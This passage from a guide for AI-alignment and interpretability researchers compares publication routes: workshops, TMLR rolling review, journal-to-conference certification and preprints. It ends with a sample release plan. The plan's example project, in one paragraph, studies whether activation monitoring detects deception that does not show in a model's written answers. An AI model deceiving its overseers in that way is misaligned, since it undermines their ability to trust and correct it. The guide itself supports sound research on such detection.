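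BlackboxNLP also has a track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results. The workshop set its 2026 deadline at 30 July and promised decisions by 8 September. Reproducing a known result is a sensible first project for newcomers because they learn the technique and already know roughly what the answer should be. If the result doesn't hold on a newer model, they can report that too.

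Many non-archival workshops still post accepted papers online, which makes them unsuitable for a group that wants to keep its data confidential until a journal accepts the article. NeurIPS workshops are one-day, in-person meetings with at most an hour of remote presentations, and a department that ignores workshop papers may be reluctant to pay for a flight to Sydney.

### Rolling review at TMLR

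At TMLR, a machine learning journal with rolling review, an academic called the action editor guides each submission through the stages below, each of which has a published time limit.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The editor checks that the paper is suitable | 1 week |
| The editor assigns at least three reviewers | 1 week |
| The reviewers write their reviews | 2 weeks, or 4 if the main text exceeds 12 pages |
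| Authors and reviewers discuss the paper, and the reviewers make recommendations | 2 to 4 weeks |
| The editor decides | 1 week |

TMLR aims to complete these stages within nine weeks for papers of up to 12 pages, but most papers take longer because people miss the deadlines. The journal also stopped taking new papers from 2 December 2025 to 5 January 2026, after a similar pause the previous winter, so a group that hopes to submit in December may want to check its news page first.

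The editor may reject a paper immediately if the authors left their names on it, altered the journal's template or repeated work from conference proceedings. Preprints and non-archival workshop papers do not count as previous publication.

TMLR accepts a paper if the evidence supports its claims and at least some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. The editor does not have to judge how important the work is. This helps a group that studied an older open-weight model, because a modest claim about that model can be well supported even though better models exist. But these criteria give authors little reason to test a newer model, so a correct TMLR paper can still be of little use to a developer.

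TMLR's discussion stage is a good time to repeat part of the study with a recent model. Authors can submit several revisions during those two to four weeks, and a group with a script that switches models should be able to add the new results. According to the TMLR questions page on JMLR's website, the journal also welcomes replications and surveys. Because TMLR is peer-reviewed, authors can post a survey in arXiv's computer science section once TMLR has accepted it.

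However, every paper that a TMLR editor sends to review becomes public, with its reviews, and stays public even if the journal rejects it or the authors withdraw it. Papers that the editor rejects at the first check stay private. Future employers will be able to read the public reviews, so a newcomer should show the paper to critical colleagues before submitting it.

### From the journal to a conference

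Authors can now sometimes publish a journal article, which their department might require, and also present the work in a talk or poster at a large machine learning conference, where colleagues would notice it. Until recently, they had to choose one or the other. On 21 October 2025, TMLR joined a scheme through which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR invite papers from journals. JMLR's FAQ about TMLR still has an outdated answer saying that no such agreement exists.

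ICLR lists three conditions for a TMLR paper:

- The journal published it recently enough. In 2026 the earliest permitted date is 1 January 2025, and the cut-off moves forward by a year every January.
- TMLR has given it a Journal-to-Conference, Featured or Outstanding Certification.
- The same authors have not already published its contributions at a conference.

Because the cut-off moves, a paper that TMLR publishes in January stays eligible for almost two years, while one published in December stays eligible for only a little over a year. Authors whose paper is nearly ready in December might prefer to wait until January to publish it.

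The third condition rules out the common practice of publishing a conference paper and then extending it for a journal. A non-archival workshop paper should not cause a problem, but an archival one might, so its authors should ask the organisers.

The journal's editors decide which papers to certify, so authors cannot count on certification. ICLR began inviting TMLR papers in 2024 and at first considered only those with one of the two highest certifications. The journal track at NeurIPS 2025 had only 34 papers, with 14 from JMLR, 20 from the *Annals of Statistics* and none from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2025). TMLR had joined the scheme only weeks before that meeting, so these figures are a poor guide to later years. TMLR was granting the new certification by February 2026. Applicants can reasonably request travel money in a grant application in case they are invited, but planning a thesis around an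 invitation is risky.

### Less checking before release

Preprints can contain claims that no one outside the research group has checked. The journal version of the R1 paper added detail and that of the emergent misalignment paper added new experiments, but both kept the main findings of their preprints. However, both papers were published in *Nature*, and a preprint with a fatal error would not have been, so these cases cannot show how often preprints turn out to be wrong.

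Readers also find mistakes after release, as they did with GRPO and with an early measure of faithful reasoning. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, relied partly on other laboratories' replications when he judged that DeepSeek's method worked. This kind of checking can be faster and more thorough than peer review, but only well-known papers reliably get it, and a newcomer's preprint may go a year without a careful reader.

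The group can make up for some of this by asking two or three people outside the project to read the draft, including one who uses the technique regularly. Authors should also list the changes at the top of each new version, because readers of the first version may keep citing a number that the authors have since corrected.

### Strain on fast venues

The ease of early release attracts many other authors too. arXiv has been rejecting a growing share of submissions, and the number it holds for closer inspection has grown even faster. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, told CERN Courier that this puts a major strain on staff and volunteers. He added that tools for detecting machine-written text don't stay useful for long, because language models improve and authors adapt. Times Higher Education reported in May 2026 that some academics doubt arXiv can enforce its new penalties on this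 scale.

An honest newcomer may wait longer for moderation, and so should not promise a funder that a preprint will appear on a particular day.

Conferences and journals face similar pressure. NeurIPS limited each 2026 workshop to eight organisers and each organiser to two proposals to protect quality. TMLR's default quota is six papers a year for each reviewer and 12 for each action editor. Since every paper needs at least three reviewers, 100 extra papers would use up the yearly quotas of at least 50 reviewers and about eight action editors. If submissions grow faster than the number of willing reviewers, rolling review will slow too.

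### Showing the work to competitors

A preprint also shows competitors what a group has found and how. They may extend the result before the group does, and a team with more computing power could test ten more models in a week. Structural biologists greatly overestimated the risk of being scooped, but the archive they used keeps unpublished structures hidden, so that finding offers limited reassurance to people who post their results publicly.

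Keeping a finished result private is risky as well, because another group may publish first. A sensible compromise is to release the result once the obvious next experiment is done or well under way. Authors should usually post a preprint by the time they submit a paper to TMLR, because the journal makes submissions public without the authors' names and a preprint shows whose work it is.

### A release plan for one project

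Suppose a psychologist, a doctoral student and a machine learning researcher study whether monitoring a model's activations can detect deception that doesn't show in its written answers. They finish their first experiments in April, and the psychologist's department counts only journal articles. The plan below uses 2026 dates, which will shift slightly each year.

| Month | Version | Venue | Audience |
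|---|---|---|---|
| April | Full draft | Email to three specialists | People who can find errors before release |
| Early May | Version 1, with code and stored answers | arXiv | Researchers who might use or challenge the result |
| Early May | Short version | Non-archival interpretability workshop, held in July | Specialists in the technique |
| Late May | Two-page summary in plain language | LessWrong | Alignment researchers and developers' safety staff who may not read the full paper |
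| August | Version 2, re-run on the models that the selection rule now picks | TMLR, and arXiv on the same day | Reviewers, and readers of version 1 |
| October | Revision, with a sentinel test on any important new model | TMLR | Reviewers |
| December | Final version | TMLR and arXiv | Hiring, promotion and grant committees |
| Following year | Poster, if TMLR certifies the paper | ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS | Machine learning researchers in other areas |

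Other alignment researchers can read the result about seven months before the journal publishes it. By the time it's published there, it has been presented at a workshop, tested on a second set of models and read by three reviewers, and the department can count the article. The machine learning researcher submits the preprint, so the psychologist doesn't need an endorser.

The August date leaves time for workshop comments and the re-run. At TMLR's 2024 median speed, a paper submitted in mid-August gets a decision in late November. If the journal rejects it, the group can revise over the winter and resubmit in January, or try a different journal. The preprint remains available in either case.

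Some groups should change the plan. If the psychologist's department recognises only psychology journals, version 2 should go to one of those, and the December row may move well into the following year. If the machine learning researcher needs a conference paper more than the psychologist needs an article, the group can submit to NeurIPS in May, but not while the same paper is under review at TMLR. The group should decide before April, because TMLR will not accept work that a conference has already published.

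### Delays that early release leaves in place

These routes help only once there is a result. In the ERC example, a preprint at month 30 would reach readers six months before the conference, or 17 months before if the paper needed three attempts, but the technique would still be at least 30 months old.

Slow data collection has the same effect. If a psychologist needs a year to recruit participants to judge a model's answers, those answers are at least a year old when the analysis begins. A study's evaluation lag is the time from the release of the newest model it names to the study's publication. If the psychologist had chosen DeepSeek's R1 on the day of its release and posted the study on 17 October 2026, the lag would have been almost 21 months. On that October date, DeepSeek released an update to a newer model, V4.1 Flash.

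Even a quick study is dated if it starts with an old model. Researchers who must wait for a grant or for participants would do better to run a small pilot on an open-weight model, post the results while the main study is under way, and choose the main study's models on the first day of data collection.
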